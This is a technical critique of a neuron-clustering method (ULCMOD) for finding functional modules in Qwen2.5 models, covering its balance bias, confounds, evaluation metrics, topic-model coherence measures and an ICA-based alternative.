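| 15 | 16.5 | 96% | 82% | 16% |
| 20 | 9.3 | 96% | 73% | 5% |

The percentages are shares of the largest possible $B$. They don't measure the true sizes of the groups in the model, if there are any, because k-means has its own biases and a single tiny module is enough to give a very low score. But they do show that not every method finds equal-sized clusters in these activations.

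Yu and colleagues count the higher balance scores as a success, which is reasonable if the aim is a set of modules that are all large enough to study. But the scores aren't evidence that Qwen2.5 uses about as many neurons for programming as for stories, because ULCMOD would strongly favour equal sizes even if the model used ten times as many for one as for the other.

### A real division that the objective rejects

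Suppose the true groups are unequal, with 90 neurons responding to topic X and 10 to topic Y, and there are $m$ texts on each topic. Every neuron has a value of 1 on texts about its own topic and −1 on the others. The correct partition is obvious, and its activation modularity $\xi$ is 1, the highest possible value for this table.

Now move $x$ of the X neurons into the module for Y and leave the texts where they are. Each move replaces $m$ cells of 1 with $m$ cells of −1, so

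$$\xi = 1 - \frac{x}{50}$$

The modules now have $90 - x$ and $10 + x$ neurons, so the balance score is

$$B = \frac{m\,(90-x)(10+x)}{50}$$

Their product is the quantity that ULCMOD maximises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{m}{50}\left(1-\frac{x}{50}\right)(90-x)(10+x)$$

| X neurons moved | $\xi$ | $B/m$ | $\mathcal{L}/m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 25.5 | 23.0 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 32.0 | 25.6 |
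| 14 | 0.72 | 36.5 | 26.3 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 42.0 | 25.2 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 50.0 | 10.0 |

The best whole number is 14, not 0, which puts 14 of topic X's neurons in the 24-neuron module for topic Y. Starting IterD from the correct partition wouldn't help either. Its first neuron pass would move X neurons one at a time until it had moved 14, because each of those moves raises $\mathcal{L}$. Since the X neurons are identical, it would move whichever 14 came first in the list.

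Real neurons differ in how specialised they are, which partly defends ULCMOD. Moving a neuron with almost no preference lowers activation modularity only slightly, so the search should be more likely to move weakly specialised neurons than strongly specialised ones. The most specialised neurons could then stay in the right modules even if the boundaries were wrong. But weakly specialised neurons may be very common. In the Llama and Mistral models that Xiao and colleagues studied, the average neuron predicted a text's category no better than chance. If Qwen2.5 is similar, the need for balance may have determined where a large share of its neurons were placed.

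Yu and colleagues defend the one-module rule by saying that a module marks only a neuron's primary function. That works well for a neuron that is very active on programming and fairly active on mathematics. It doesn't work for the 14 neurons in the example, because they ended up in the module whose texts they are least active on.

One could easily measure how common this is by comparing each neuron's average activation on its own module's texts with its average on every other module's texts, and counting the neurons that are more active elsewhere. One could also drop the neurons that have only a slight preference and check whether the modules' names and layer positions stay the same. Yu and colleagues report neither check.

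### Do large modules split into smaller ones?

Yu and colleagues compared partitions of the 3B model into 10, 15 and 20 modules and concluded that its functions form a hierarchy. At $K = 20$, several more specialised modules, including Code Analysis & Debugging and Software & System Programming, replace the Algorithmic Programming module found at $K = 10$. Similarly, Creative Writing, Formal Writing and Professional Writing replace a single Writing module.

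However, ULCMOD makes a fresh partition for each value of $K$, so a module at $K = 20$ need not take its neurons from a single module at $K = 10$. The evidence for a link is that the modules have similar names and appear in similar places in a plot. Counting shared neurons would test the link directly. About 10 per cent of the Creative Writing neurons would come from any given module at $K = 10$ if the two partitions were unrelated, and all of them would come from Writing in a strict hierarchy. Yu and colleagues don't report this overlap.

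We could also predict the split from the equal group sizes. The search used about 1,000 writing texts, and the average sample group has 700 texts at $K = 10$ and 350 at $K = 20$. If the modules don't mix categories much, the writing texts will fill between one and two modules at $K = 10$ and about three at $K = 20$, which is the number of writing modules Yu and colleagues name. We therefore learn little about the model from the number of writing modules, but the division between creative and professional writing is more informative because a random split of the texts would not produce it.

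The modules' roughly equal sizes are evidence against a strict hierarchy, in which the three writing modules at $K = 20$ would all come from one module at $K = 10$. The 3B model has 396,288 feed-forward neurons, so an average module has about 39,600 neurons at $K = 10$ and 19,800 at $K = 20$. Three average modules at $K = 20$ have about 59,400 neurons, and at least a third of those neurons would have to come from outside an average $K = 10$ module. The reported balance scores leave some room for unequal modules, so a strict split is still possible, but the three writing modules would have to be well below average size or the $K = 10$ module well above it.

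Like $\mathcal{L}$, the other scores don't identify a correct $K$. Activation modularity rises with $K$ even for k-means, from 0.400 with five clusters to 0.903 with twenty in the 7B model, because smaller blocks can fit the table more closely. Predicting a text's category from module activity improves up to about 15 modules and then levels off, but that measure depends on the labels.

Yu and colleagues compare raising $K$ to zooming in. This fairly defends using several values, since coarse and fine descriptions can both be useful, but it also means that the number of modules is a choice of scale rather than a discovery about Qwen2.5. Their better argument is that programming, mathematics and writing appear at every level they examined, so these topics don't depend on one particular choice of $K$.

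Running ULCMOD on shuffled data, as a control, would show how high $\xi$ gets without any shared structure. Randomly reordering each neuron's values across the texts, separately for each neuron, preserves its range of activity but stops the neurons from rising and falling together. The modules would presumably still be almost equal in size.

### Length, language and format

Averaging over tokens can make text length look like a topic. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on the first token and 0.1 on every later token, regardless of the text's length. Its average would be 1.09 on a text of 10 tokens and 0.12 on a text of 500 tokens. After z-scoring, it would have high values on short texts and low values on long ones, so ULCMOD would tend to group it with short queries.

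Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 that depend on position. A fixed opening could have a similar effect. Chat models often receive the same system message before every request, and it makes up a larger share of a short text than of a long one. Yu and colleagues don't say whether their texts included such a message.

Averages over a few tokens also vary more than averages over hundreds, so short texts are more likely to have extreme values. They could therefore rank at the top of the lists the language model used for its summaries.

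For these reasons, the Information Retrieval module may be partly or even mostly a product of text length. The evidence doesn't settle this, because short texts are often requests for a fact, and recalling facts may well involve particular neurons. Cutting all the texts to the same number of tokens would remove much of the difference in length. Testing short requests for stories and long factual questions would separate length from task more directly.

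Language is easier to recognise, because the summary of the Non-English module describes varied tasks that share the use of other languages. The module therefore shouldn't count as evidence of a translation function. At $K = 10$, Translation & Linguistics is a separate module from Non-English 2, so the task may matter too. But translation requests often mix two languages, which could also explain the separation.

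The format of the texts may matter most for programming and mathematics. For the foundational part of Infinity-Instruct, Li and colleagues favoured coding instructions that resemble the prompts in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, and mathematics instructions that resemble the problems in GSM8K and MATH. Such instructions may share a layout as well as a subject. The summary of the Math & Code module mentions input and output formats and worked examples. A neuron that responds to this layout would probably end up in the same module as one that responds to algorithms. Rewriting the problems as ordinary prose would help to separate the two kinds of neuron.

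ULCMOD is meant to find whatever a group of texts has in common, which need not be a topic in the everyday sense. If some neurons respond to another language or to a programming layout, that is a real fact about the model, so clusters based on language or format are reasonable results, provided their names are accurate. This defence is weaker for clusters based on length, because the neuron in the example doesn't respond to text length at all, and the difference is created by averaging.

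### Where the modules lie in the model

Yu and colleagues counted how many neurons each module has in each layer of the 3B model. At $K = 5$, they report that Information Retrieval needs only the lower layers, while Math & Code needs deeper ones. At $K = 10$, they find that Information Retrieval and Direct Queries peak sharply at layers 1 and 2. Algorithmic Programming peaks at layer 23, Role-Playing at layer 26, and Mathematics & Physics at layers 15 and 32. Writing has neurons throughout the middle layers, and Translation & Linguistics has a fairly even spread.

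This is some of the better evidence that the modules reflect the model. The objective doesn't include layer numbers, so it can't directly reward a module for having its neurons in one part of the network. If the assignments were unrelated to layer, each module would have roughly the same share of every layer.

The profiles aren't independent, though. Every neuron must belong to one module, so the counts in each layer of the 3B model add up to 11,008. An average module at $K = 5$ has about 79,000 neurons, enough to fill seven layers. If Information Retrieval has most of the neurons in the early layers, more of the other modules' neurons must be in later layers. This could explain some of the apparent depth of Math & Code.

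Yu and colleagues explain the pattern by cognitive complexity, with simple functions in the early layers and complex reasoning in the later ones. But they don't measure complexity separately, and the order isn't obvious in advance. For example, it isn't clear why playing a role should be more complex than writing a story. If Information Retrieval is a group of neurons that favour short texts, its early peak has nothing to do with how simple retrieval is. The early peak may still have a parallel in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, which studies units other than neurons and finds most components for concepts such as countries in the first layer.

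Neuron counts also can't show which layers a function needs. Every text passes through all the layers, and a module contains only the neurons that are relatively more active on its texts or that the method moved there for balance. Neurons in other modules may be just as necessary for the answer. Researchers can test this only by switching neurons off.

Non-English 2 has the most interesting profile, with many neurons in the early and late layers and very few in the middle. Yu and colleagues suggest, as other researchers have, that the model converts other languages into an English-centred form, works on that, and converts the result back. Nothing in the objective favours a profile with two separate peaks. But the name implies that there is a second non-English module at $K = 10$, which may contain neurons from the middle layers. A claim about how the model processes other languages would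 therefore need to be based on the two profiles added together.

### The plot of the neurons

Yu and colleagues also plotted each neuron of the 3B model as a point in two dimensions, coloured by module. They report that related modules lie close together, with programming, mathematics and science forming one large region. Linguistics and translation often appear near the centre, which they take as a sign that other functions rely on these skills. They describe the layout as a spatial arrangement of functions within the model.

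But a neuron has no location in a transformer apart from its layer, so the distances in the plot most likely show how similar the neurons' activity is across the texts, although Yu and colleagues don't explain how they computed the positions. If that's right, we should expect each module to form its own patch, because ULCMOD grouped the neurons by their activity.

Which patches are neighbours is more informative, since the objective doesn't require programming to be close to mathematics. The two modules' neurons probably do have similar activity, whether because of the subject or the layout of the exercises. Larger distances are less reliable, because any method that flattens thousands of dimensions into two has to distort some distances. A central position is also ambiguous, since the neurons there could be ones that other skills rely on or ones that aren't clearly more active on any one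 kind of text. It would be safer to compare two modules by correlating their average activity across all 7,000 texts, which needs no plot.

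## How are coherence and separation measured?

A cluster is coherent if its neurons are active on the same texts, and well separated if they are much less active on other clusters' texts. Yu and colleagues assess ULCMOD's modules with activation modularity $\xi$, a heatmap, a classifier and cosine similarities. The classifier and the cosine similarities use the seven category labels, which ULCMOD's search did not use, while $\xi$ and the heatmap need only the activation matrix.

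### What a value of ξ means

Each neuron's z-scores average to zero, so a random partition has a $\xi$ of about 0. With five modules, ULCMOD reaches 0.445 on the 7B model, which means that a neuron's activity on its own module's texts is on average 0.445 standard deviations above its mean.

If the modules are equal in size, the cells outside them must average −0.445/4, or −0.111, so the gap between inside and outside is a modest 0.556 standard deviations. If a neuron had exactly these averages and its activity followed a bell curve, a text from its own module would activate it more than a text from another module about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

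We can also ask how much of such a neuron's variation its module accounts for. It averages $\xi$ on a share $1/K$ of the texts and $-\xi/(K-1)$ on the rest. Its total variance is 1, because of the z-scoring, and the variance between the two groups of texts is

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\xi^2 + \frac{K-1}{K}\left(\frac{\xi}{K-1}\right)^2 = \frac{\xi^2}{K-1}$$

This is about 5 per cent with five, ten, fifteen or twenty modules. So although $\xi$ more than doubles between five and twenty modules, the modules may not describe the neurons any better. The average over real neurons may be higher than 5 per cent, since a few very specialised neurons can raise it a lot.

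### How much could come from noise?

ULCMOD chooses the partition that makes the values in the blocks high, so it would find a positive $\xi$ even in random numbers. Suppose every cell is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a module has $m$ texts, a neuron's average over them has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m}$. Putting each neuron in the module where its average is highest gives a $\xi$ of about $c_K/\sqrt{m}$, where $c_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from the same bell curve. For $K = 5$, $c_K$ is 1.16 and $m$ is 1,400, so $\xi$ is about 0.031.

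Fitting the texts to the neurons as well can add only a little. For equal modules with $n$ neurons each, a standard inequality for Gaussian variables gives the approximate ceiling

$$\xi_{\text{noise}} \lesssim c_K\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

| Modules (7B model) | $\xi$ for ULCMOD | Approximate ceiling for independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.445 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.702 | 0.065 |
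| 15 | 0.870 | 0.090 |
| 20 | 1.008 | 0.111 |

The reported values are 9 to 13 times the ceiling, so the modules are clearly not just a fit to independent noise.

However, this test is easy to pass, because neurons' activity can rise and fall together without the neurons forming distinct clusters. Suppose half of the neurons become steadily more active as texts get longer, the other half become less active, and text length follows a bell curve. If we pair the first half with the longer texts and the second half with the shorter ones, $\xi$ is 0.80, the average distance from zero of a value drawn from a standard bell curve. But text length is a continuous scale that we have cut in the middle, so the texts don't form two distinct kinds. $\xi$ measures how much neurons vary together, so it can be high even when there are no gaps between the clusters.

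### The heatmap

For the 7B model with ten modules, Yu and colleagues drew a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell shows the average z-score of one module's neurons on one module's texts. The scores are high on the diagonal, where each module's neurons are paired with its own texts, and mostly near zero or negative elsewhere. They take this as clear visual evidence that the neurons within each module are active together and that the modules are functionally separate from each other.

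Much of this pattern follows from the method. ULCMOD forms the groups to make the diagonal high, so running it on noise would also produce a diagonal, at about 0.065 instead of 0.7. The noise would look blank on the colour scale used here, which runs from −0.8 to 0.8, but as orderly as the real result on a scale that ended at 0.07. The pale background isn't separate evidence, because if a module's neurons average 0.7 on their own texts, they must average about −0.08 on the rest.

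Each cell also averages about 37 million activations, so a cell could be red because a minority of its neurons respond very strongly. The heatmap is more useful for finding overlap, because a red cell off the diagonal would mean one module's neurons are also active on another module's texts.

A stronger test would use texts left out of the search. It could use half of the neurons to assign each of the 1,400 held-out texts to a module, then check whether the diagonal reappears in the other half. Yu and colleagues don't report such a test.

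### The comparison with other clustering methods

Yu and colleagues compared ULCMOD with five established methods. K-means appears in its usual form and in a faster version that works on small batches of data. Agglomerative clustering starts with many small groups and repeatedly merges the two most similar ones. Spectral clustering groups items using a graph of their similarities, and spectral co-clustering is Dhillon's method. With ten modules on the 7B model, the results were:

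| Method | $\mathcal{L}$ (millions) | $\xi$ | $B$ (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULCMOD | 25.2 | 0.702 | 35.9 |
| Spectral co-clustering | 16.9 | 0.522 | 32.3 |
| k-means | 13.1 | 0.639 | 20.6 |
| Mini-batch k-means | 12.5 | 0.624 | 20.1 |
| Agglomerative | 9.8 | 0.518 | 18.8 |
| Spectral | 1.3 | 0.384 | 3.4 |

ULCMOD has the highest $\mathcal{L}$ for all three models at all four module counts. But it is the only one of the six methods that maximises $\mathcal{L}$, so this result mainly shows that its search algorithm, IterD, works. IterD can start from a k-means partition and never lowers $\mathcal{L}$, so if the reported results used that start, ULCMOD could not have scored below k-means. Yu and colleagues don't say which start they used.

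The $\xi$ column is a fairer comparison, although none of the other methods maximises $\xi$ either. ULCMOD has the highest $\xi$ in all twelve cases, even though it also has to keep the modules balanced. In the table, its lead over k-means is 10 per cent on $\xi$ and 74 per cent on $B$, so most of its advantage over k-means in $\mathcal{L}$ comes from more equal module sizes.

The other methods were also at a disadvantage. They clustered a compressed version of each neuron's activity, and Yu and colleagues ran the most computationally demanding ones on 10,000 k-means centres instead of the neurons themselves. In the 3B model, spectral clustering with five groups has a $\xi$ of 0.001, which is what random assignment would give. Either the method failed on this data or the neuron groups were paired with the wrong texts, so scoring higher than it is weak evidence that another method works well.

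### Informativeness

Yu and colleagues use a score called informativeness to test whether the modules carry information about the seven categories. As when naming the modules, they average each text's z-scores within each neuron group, which reduces the 7B model's 530,432 activations to $K$ numbers. They then train a linear classifier on the 7,000 texts used in the search. For each category, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the $K$ numbers, and it picks the category with the highest sum. The score is the share of the 1,400 held-out texts that it labels correctly, compared with 14.3 per cent for guessing.

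With logistic regression, one of the two classifiers they tried, the results for the 7B model were:

| Modules | ULCMOD | Best of the other five | Lead (points) | Lead needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.0% | 52.5% | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 75.4% | 73.4% | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 15 | 82.4% | 79.1% | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 81.8% | 79.9% | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The last column allows for chance in the choice of test texts. If a classifier's true accuracy is $p$, its accuracy on 1,400 random texts has a standard error of

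$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{1400}}$$

An accuracy of 80 per cent has a standard error of 1.07 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points. By the usual 95 per cent standard, a lead should be at least 1.96 times the latter, or about 3 points. The leads with 5 and 15 modules meet this threshold, but those with 10 and 20 don't.

ULCMOD beats the best alternative in all 24 comparisons, which cover three models, four numbers of modules and two classifiers. Its lead exceeds the sampling error in 11 of them: all six with 15 modules, four of the six with 5, one of the six with 20 and none with 10. The comparisons aren't independent, because they use the same test texts and each pair of classifiers uses the same features.

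The calculation is also somewhat too strict, because it treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of texts. With 20 modules, ULCMOD's lead of 1.9 points amounts to 27 texts. A paired test would find this lead significant if there were fewer than about 190 texts that only one classifier got right. Yu and colleagues don't report that number. I think ULCMOD probably has a small real advantage, but the evidence is much weaker than the table of $\mathcal{L}$ values might suggest.

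The score can be high even if no single module matches a category. For example, the classifier might recognise coding texts because they are high on two modules and low on a third. Discoveries that the labels don't cover, such as the role-play module, also don't raise the score.

### The missing baselines

Guessing is too weak a baseline for the informativeness score, because random groups of neurons might also beat it. If we divided the 7B model's neurons into 20 random groups, each would have about 26,500 neurons, and the 20 averages for a text would be close together. But they would differ slightly, and the differences would be the same every time the model processed that text, so a classifier could amplify them and learn from them. We don't know how accurate it would be, but it could easily score well above the 14.3 per cent expected from guessing.

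A classifier might be able to identify a text's topic without using the language model's neurons. Brackets and indentation suggest code, digits and formulas suggest mathematics, and a mixture of Chinese and English suggests translation. One could test this by reducing each text to $K$ numbers based on its words and training the same classifier on them. If it also scored about 82 per cent, the modules could still be real, but their informativeness would tell us little beyond what is visible in the text.

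The sampling error above covers only the choice of test texts, so a third useful comparison would be between repeated runs of ULCMOD.

Yu and colleagues report none of these three comparisons. The code release by rank-Yu, *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models*, lists six steps, from generating the dataset to evaluating the classifier, and describes none of them as a random-group control or a repeated run.

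Comparing neuron groups with random ones can change how we read a score. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by their effect on predictions. They count a prompt as explained if, in at least one layer, removing a community changes the prediction and keeping that community while removing nearly all the other neurons preserves it. In one experiment, their communities explained 9.94 per cent of prompts. They then shuffled the neurons between communities within each layer, which kept every community's size and layers the same. The shuffled communities still explained 2.91 per cent of prompts, so that figure, rather than zero, is the baseline for judging the real communities.

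### Cosine similarity between categories

Yu and colleagues also compared the categories directly. Let $x_s$ be the list of $K$ module averages for text $s$. The cosine of two such lists is

$$\cos(x_s, x_{s'}) = \frac{x_s\cdot x_{s'}}{\lVert x_s\rVert\,\lVert x_{s'}\rVert}$$

It is 1 if the two texts raise and lower the modules in the same proportions, about 0 if their patterns are unrelated, and −1 if the patterns are opposite. Let $M_c$ be the number of texts in category $c$, and let $x_{c,i}$ be the list for the $i$-th of them. The separation measure for categories $c$ and $c'$ is the average over all pairs:

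$$\mathrm{SD}_{c,c'} = \frac{1}{M_c\,M_{c'}}\sum_{i=1}^{M_c}\sum_{j=1}^{M_{c'}}\cos(x_{c,i},\,x_{c',j})$$

The coherence of a category is the same average taken within the category, $\mathrm{SC}_c = \mathrm{SD}_{c,c}$. (The paper has $\mathrm{SC}_c = \mathrm{SD}_{c,c'}$, apparently by mistake.) Yu and colleagues call $\mathrm{SD}$ "disentanglement", which is confusing because a high value means the two categories are similar.

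They report that in the 7B model with ten modules, texts from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, have very similar patterns, while texts from different categories have contrasting patterns. The only value they give in the paper's text is 0.168, for linguistics and translation. They call this a notable similarity and attribute it to how closely related the two tasks are.

We can't interpret 0.168 without knowing how coherent the two categories are. If we scale every list to length 1 and let $v_c$ be the average of the scaled lists in category $c$, then

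$$\mathrm{SD}_{c,c'} = v_c\cdot v_{c'} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{SC}_c = \lVert v_c\rVert^2$$

Coherence therefore can't be negative, and the similarity between two categories can't exceed $\sqrt{\mathrm{SC}_c\,\mathrm{SC}_{c'}}$. If linguistics and translation each had a coherence of 0.20, a similarity of 0.168 would be 84 per cent of the maximum, and the modules would barely separate them. With a coherence of 0.60 each, the same similarity would be only 28 per cent of the maximum.

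The colour scale in the published plot ends at 0.20. If no value exceeds that, the two categories are almost indistinguishable by this measure, and even texts from the same category are only weakly similar on average. But Yu and colleagues may have capped the scale to make small differences visible, so the true coherence could be higher.

Cosines also ignore the size of a response, so a text that raises one module by 0.01 counts as much as one that raises it by 2. If two texts each make most neurons more active, both have positive values for nearly every module, and their cosine will be high whatever the texts are about.

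### What topic modelling adds

All of these scores depend on neuron activity or fixed labels, and none measures whether a person would recognise a module's texts as belonging together. Researchers in topic modelling have worked on this problem for years. A topic model sorts documents into themes without labels and usually presents each theme as a list of its most probable words. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, take coherence to mean that people who see the words together can identify a category.

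The standard automatic measure is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words,

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i,w_j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i,w_j)}$$

where $P(w_i)$ is the share of passages in a reference collection that contain the word, and $P(w_i,w_j)$ is the share that contain both. Suppose each word appears in 1 per cent of passages. If they are unrelated, they appear together in 0.01 per cent, and the score is 0. If they appear together in 0.5 per cent, it is 0.74, and if they always appear together, it is 1. A topic's coherence combines the scores of all pairs of its top words.

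This measure gives higher scores to rare words that seldom appear apart. In an example from Hoyle and colleagues, a topic with the words "spore", "basidia", "spores", "mycologist" and "hyphae" scores 0.456, while one with "station", "line", "bridge", "railway" and "trains" scores 0.274. Most readers would probably recognise the railway topic at least as easily.

Hoyle and colleagues tested one older topic model and two newer neural ones with human judges, and found that some models scored higher on the automatic measure, NPMI, when the judges did not rate them better. They also reviewed forty papers on neural topic models. All forty claimed better coherence, but none included a systematic human evaluation. Earlier studies had checked NPMI against human judgements only for older models, and researchers had kept using it on models with very different topics.

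For neuron clusters, one could take the words that are unusually common in a module's texts and compute their NPMI. This might work for a programming module, but it would miss modules whose texts share something other than vocabulary. For example, the words in a module for short, direct queries would have low coherence even if the module were real, because such queries can be about anything.

**Intruder tests** rely on human judgement. A judge sees a topic's top words and one word from another topic, and tries to pick out the intruder. In *Crosslingual Topic Modeling with WikiPDA* (2020), which used concepts rather than words, people found the intruder 60 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent by chance. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) describes a version in which people see a document with several topics and pick the topic that fits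 it least.

ULCMOD's modules come with texts, so a natural test would show a judge five texts from one module and one from another, and ask the judge to pick out the intruder. Unless the module is supposed to be about length or language, the intruder should be about as long as the other texts and in the same language, so that the judge can't find it without noticing a shared subject or task.

**Language-model ratings** are cheaper. In *S2WTM* (2025), GPT-4 rates how related a topic's words are from 1 to 3 and also looks for words that don't belong. *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) uses a similar scale and inserts an unrelated word, such as "Shakespeare", to check that the rater detects it. *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025) uses a scale from 0 to 5, so ratings from different papers aren't directly comparable.

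These ratings may not match what users think. In *Objectifying the Subjective*, Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 36 users to judge five topics each, from a set of 15 drawn from research papers, US Senate speeches and software discussions. The researchers also had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate every topic five times. When the model used a five-point scale and had no description of the data, its average ratings all fell between 3.8 and 4.2. The researchers found no significant correlation between the model's ratings and the users' answers. The correlation with users' agreement that a topic's words had a connected meaning was negative in all four versions of the test, ranging from −0.13 to −0.61.

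These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 15 topics, and GPT-3.5-Turbo is far weaker than current models. Newer models might well do better, but someone would have to check their ratings against human judges before relying on them.

Hingmire and colleagues also make a criticism of intruder tests that applies whichever model does the rating. Their example is two topics from a survey on immigration that share five of their top words. The researchers who ran the survey labelled one as deportation after a short time in jail and the other as deportation without prison. A judge could find an unrelated word in either list without seeing any difference between them. ULCMOD's two non-English modules could pass an intruder test in the same way, since an English text would stand out in both.

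### Would another run find the same clusters?

Stability is a separate question from coherence. If two runs of ULCMOD divide the same neurons differently, we can compare the results with the adjusted Rand index. Module numbers are arbitrary, so the index looks at pairs of neurons. Let $A$ be the number of pairs that share a module in one run, $B$ the number that share a module in the other run, $I$ the number that do so in both, and $P$ the total number of pairs. Then

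$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{I - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{A\,B}{P}$$

$E$ is the value of $I$ expected by chance. The index is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The adjustment matters because any partition puts most pairs of neurons in different modules, so even unrelated partitions agree on most pairs. For example, two unrelated partitions into ten equal modules agree on about 82 per cent of pairs.

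The index falls quickly as neurons move between modules. If each of ten equal modules keeps 70 per cent of its neurons in a second run and the rest scatter evenly over the other nine, the index is only 0.44. It is also unsuitable for testing a hierarchy, because splitting each of ten modules in half would give 0.64 even though no neuron had left its original group.

For ULCMOD, one could vary the starting partition and the order of the neurons, and repeat the search on a different collection of texts. The partitions can be compared even when the texts have nothing in common, because they group the same neurons. Computing the index separately for the most specialised neurons would also be useful. If these stay grouped together while the others change modules, the modules have a stable core and arbitrary boundaries.

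A high index would still not prove that a module reflects a topic. A module that appears only because texts differ in length could recur in every run, and in every collection that mixes short and long texts.

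## What changes when a neuron may belong to several clusters?

ULCMOD lists each neuron under one module, even if the neuron contributes to two topics. Independent component analysis and matrix factorisation avoid this by describing the activity at each token as a sum of patterns. Every neuron has a weight in every pattern, and a neuron with large weights in two patterns belongs to two clusters.

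Suppose a model has three neurons and two patterns. The code pattern has the weights (1, 1, 0) and the poetry pattern has (0, 1, 1), so the middle neuron belongs to both clusters. A code token with strength 2 produces the activations (2, 2, 0), and a poetry token of the same strength produces (0, 2, 2).

In practice we see only the activations and have to work out both the weights and the strengths, and many answers fit. For example, the patterns (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1) also fit both tokens. Adding them gives (2, 2, 0), and subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 2, 2). The first pattern would stand for general activity and the second for the difference between code and poetry. Each method needs an extra assumption to choose between such answers, and the clusters it finds depend on that assumption.

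### Independent component analysis

Neuroscientists use independent component analysis (ICA) to divide brain scans into functional networks, sets of regions that are active together. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied ICA to language models in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, using tokens in place of moments in time.

In this study, a "neuron" is one of the numbers that a feed-forward network outputs after applying its output weights, not one of the hidden neurons discussed so far. Each of these output coordinates is a weighted sum over all the hidden neurons in its layer. The small GPT-2 model has 9,216 output coordinates (768 in each of 12 layers) and four times as many hidden neurons. A functional network is therefore a set of output coordinates, and we can't translate it directly into a set of hidden neurons.

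The activity goes into a table $X$ with one row per output coordinate and one column per token. ICA looks for two smaller tables whose product is $X$:

$$X = AS$$

Each row of $S$ gives the strength of one source at every token, and the matching column of $A$ gives the weight of every output coordinate in that source. The sources should be statistically independent, so that knowing the strength of one gives no information about the others.

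1. **Whiten the signals.** ICA subtracts each row's mean, then rotates and rescales the data so that the new signals are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. If $V$ holds the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and $E$ its eigenvalues, the whitened data are $Z = E^{-1/2}V^{-1}(X - \bar X)$.
2. **Search for the sources.** Rotating whitened data leaves the signals uncorrelated, so correlation can't identify the sources. A sum of independent signals usually looks more like a bell curve than the signals themselves do, so the FastICA algorithm looks for directions $w$ in which the values $w\cdot z$ look least like a bell curve. It repeats the update below, where $g$ is a fixed non-linear function and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens, and rescales $w$ to length 1 each time. It also keeps the directions for different sources perpendicular.

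$$w_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}[z\,g(w\cdot z)] - \mathbb{E}[g'(w\cdot z)]\,w$$

3. **Recover the weights.** Undoing the whitening gives $A$.
4. **Apply a threshold.** The output coordinates with large enough weights in a column of $A$ form a functional network. A coordinate can pass the threshold in several columns.

ICA's independence assumption doesn't suit topics well, because topics tend to exclude each other. In the three-neuron example, suppose every token is either code or poetry, with strength 2. The middle neuron's activation is then always 2, so subtracting its mean leaves only zeros. ICA would find a single pattern in which the other two neurons have weights of opposite sign, and the shared neuron would belong to no cluster.

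The threshold also favours coordinates that vary a lot. Since the sources are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the weight of coordinate $r$ in source $k$ is

$$A_{r,k} = \sigma_r\,\rho_{r,k}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the coordinate's standard deviation and $\rho_{r,k}$ is its correlation with the source. A coordinate with $\sigma = 20$ and a correlation of 0.1 has a weight of 2, while one with $\sigma = 1$ and a correlation of 0.9 has a weight of only 0.9. Liu and colleagues describe centring and whitening but not rescaling each coordinate first, so their networks may consist largely of coordinates with unusually large swings.

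### Which networks recur on which texts?

Liu and colleagues studied GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B-base using news articles, encyclopedia entries, mathematical texts and code. For each model, they ran ICA on 100 texts of each type together and kept ten networks as templates. They then ran ICA separately on each of another 100 texts and counted the networks that resembled a template.

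Their measure of resemblance is intersection over union, the number of coordinates that two networks share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(N_1,N_2) = \frac{|N_1\cap N_2|}{|N_1\cup N_2|}$$

They counted an IoU above 0.2 as a match because they judged such networks to be reasonably similar. For two networks of equal size, this means sharing more than a third of their coordinates. Two random sets that each contain 1 per cent of the coordinates would have an IoU of about 0.005, so the threshold is well above chance. But if the same high-variance coordinates enter most networks, unrelated networks will overlap much more than random sets.

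In Qwen, five of the ten templates had at least 50 matches on some type of text:

| Template | News | Encyclopedia | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 59 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 64 | 73 | 55 | 58 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| 10 | 64 | 70 | 55 | 2 |

Template 8 is the clearest sign of specialisation because it matched 64 networks on code and none elsewhere, though it could reflect the layout of code as easily as its content. Template 7 appeared on every type of text, and template 10 on everything except code. If the general and specialised networks share neurons, a rule of one cluster per neuron would hide that overlap.

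The comparison assumes that all four columns use the same ten templates, which the paper's description suggests but doesn't state. If Liu and colleagues had made separate templates for each type of text, "template 7" would be a different network in each column, and the table couldn't show which networks the text types share.

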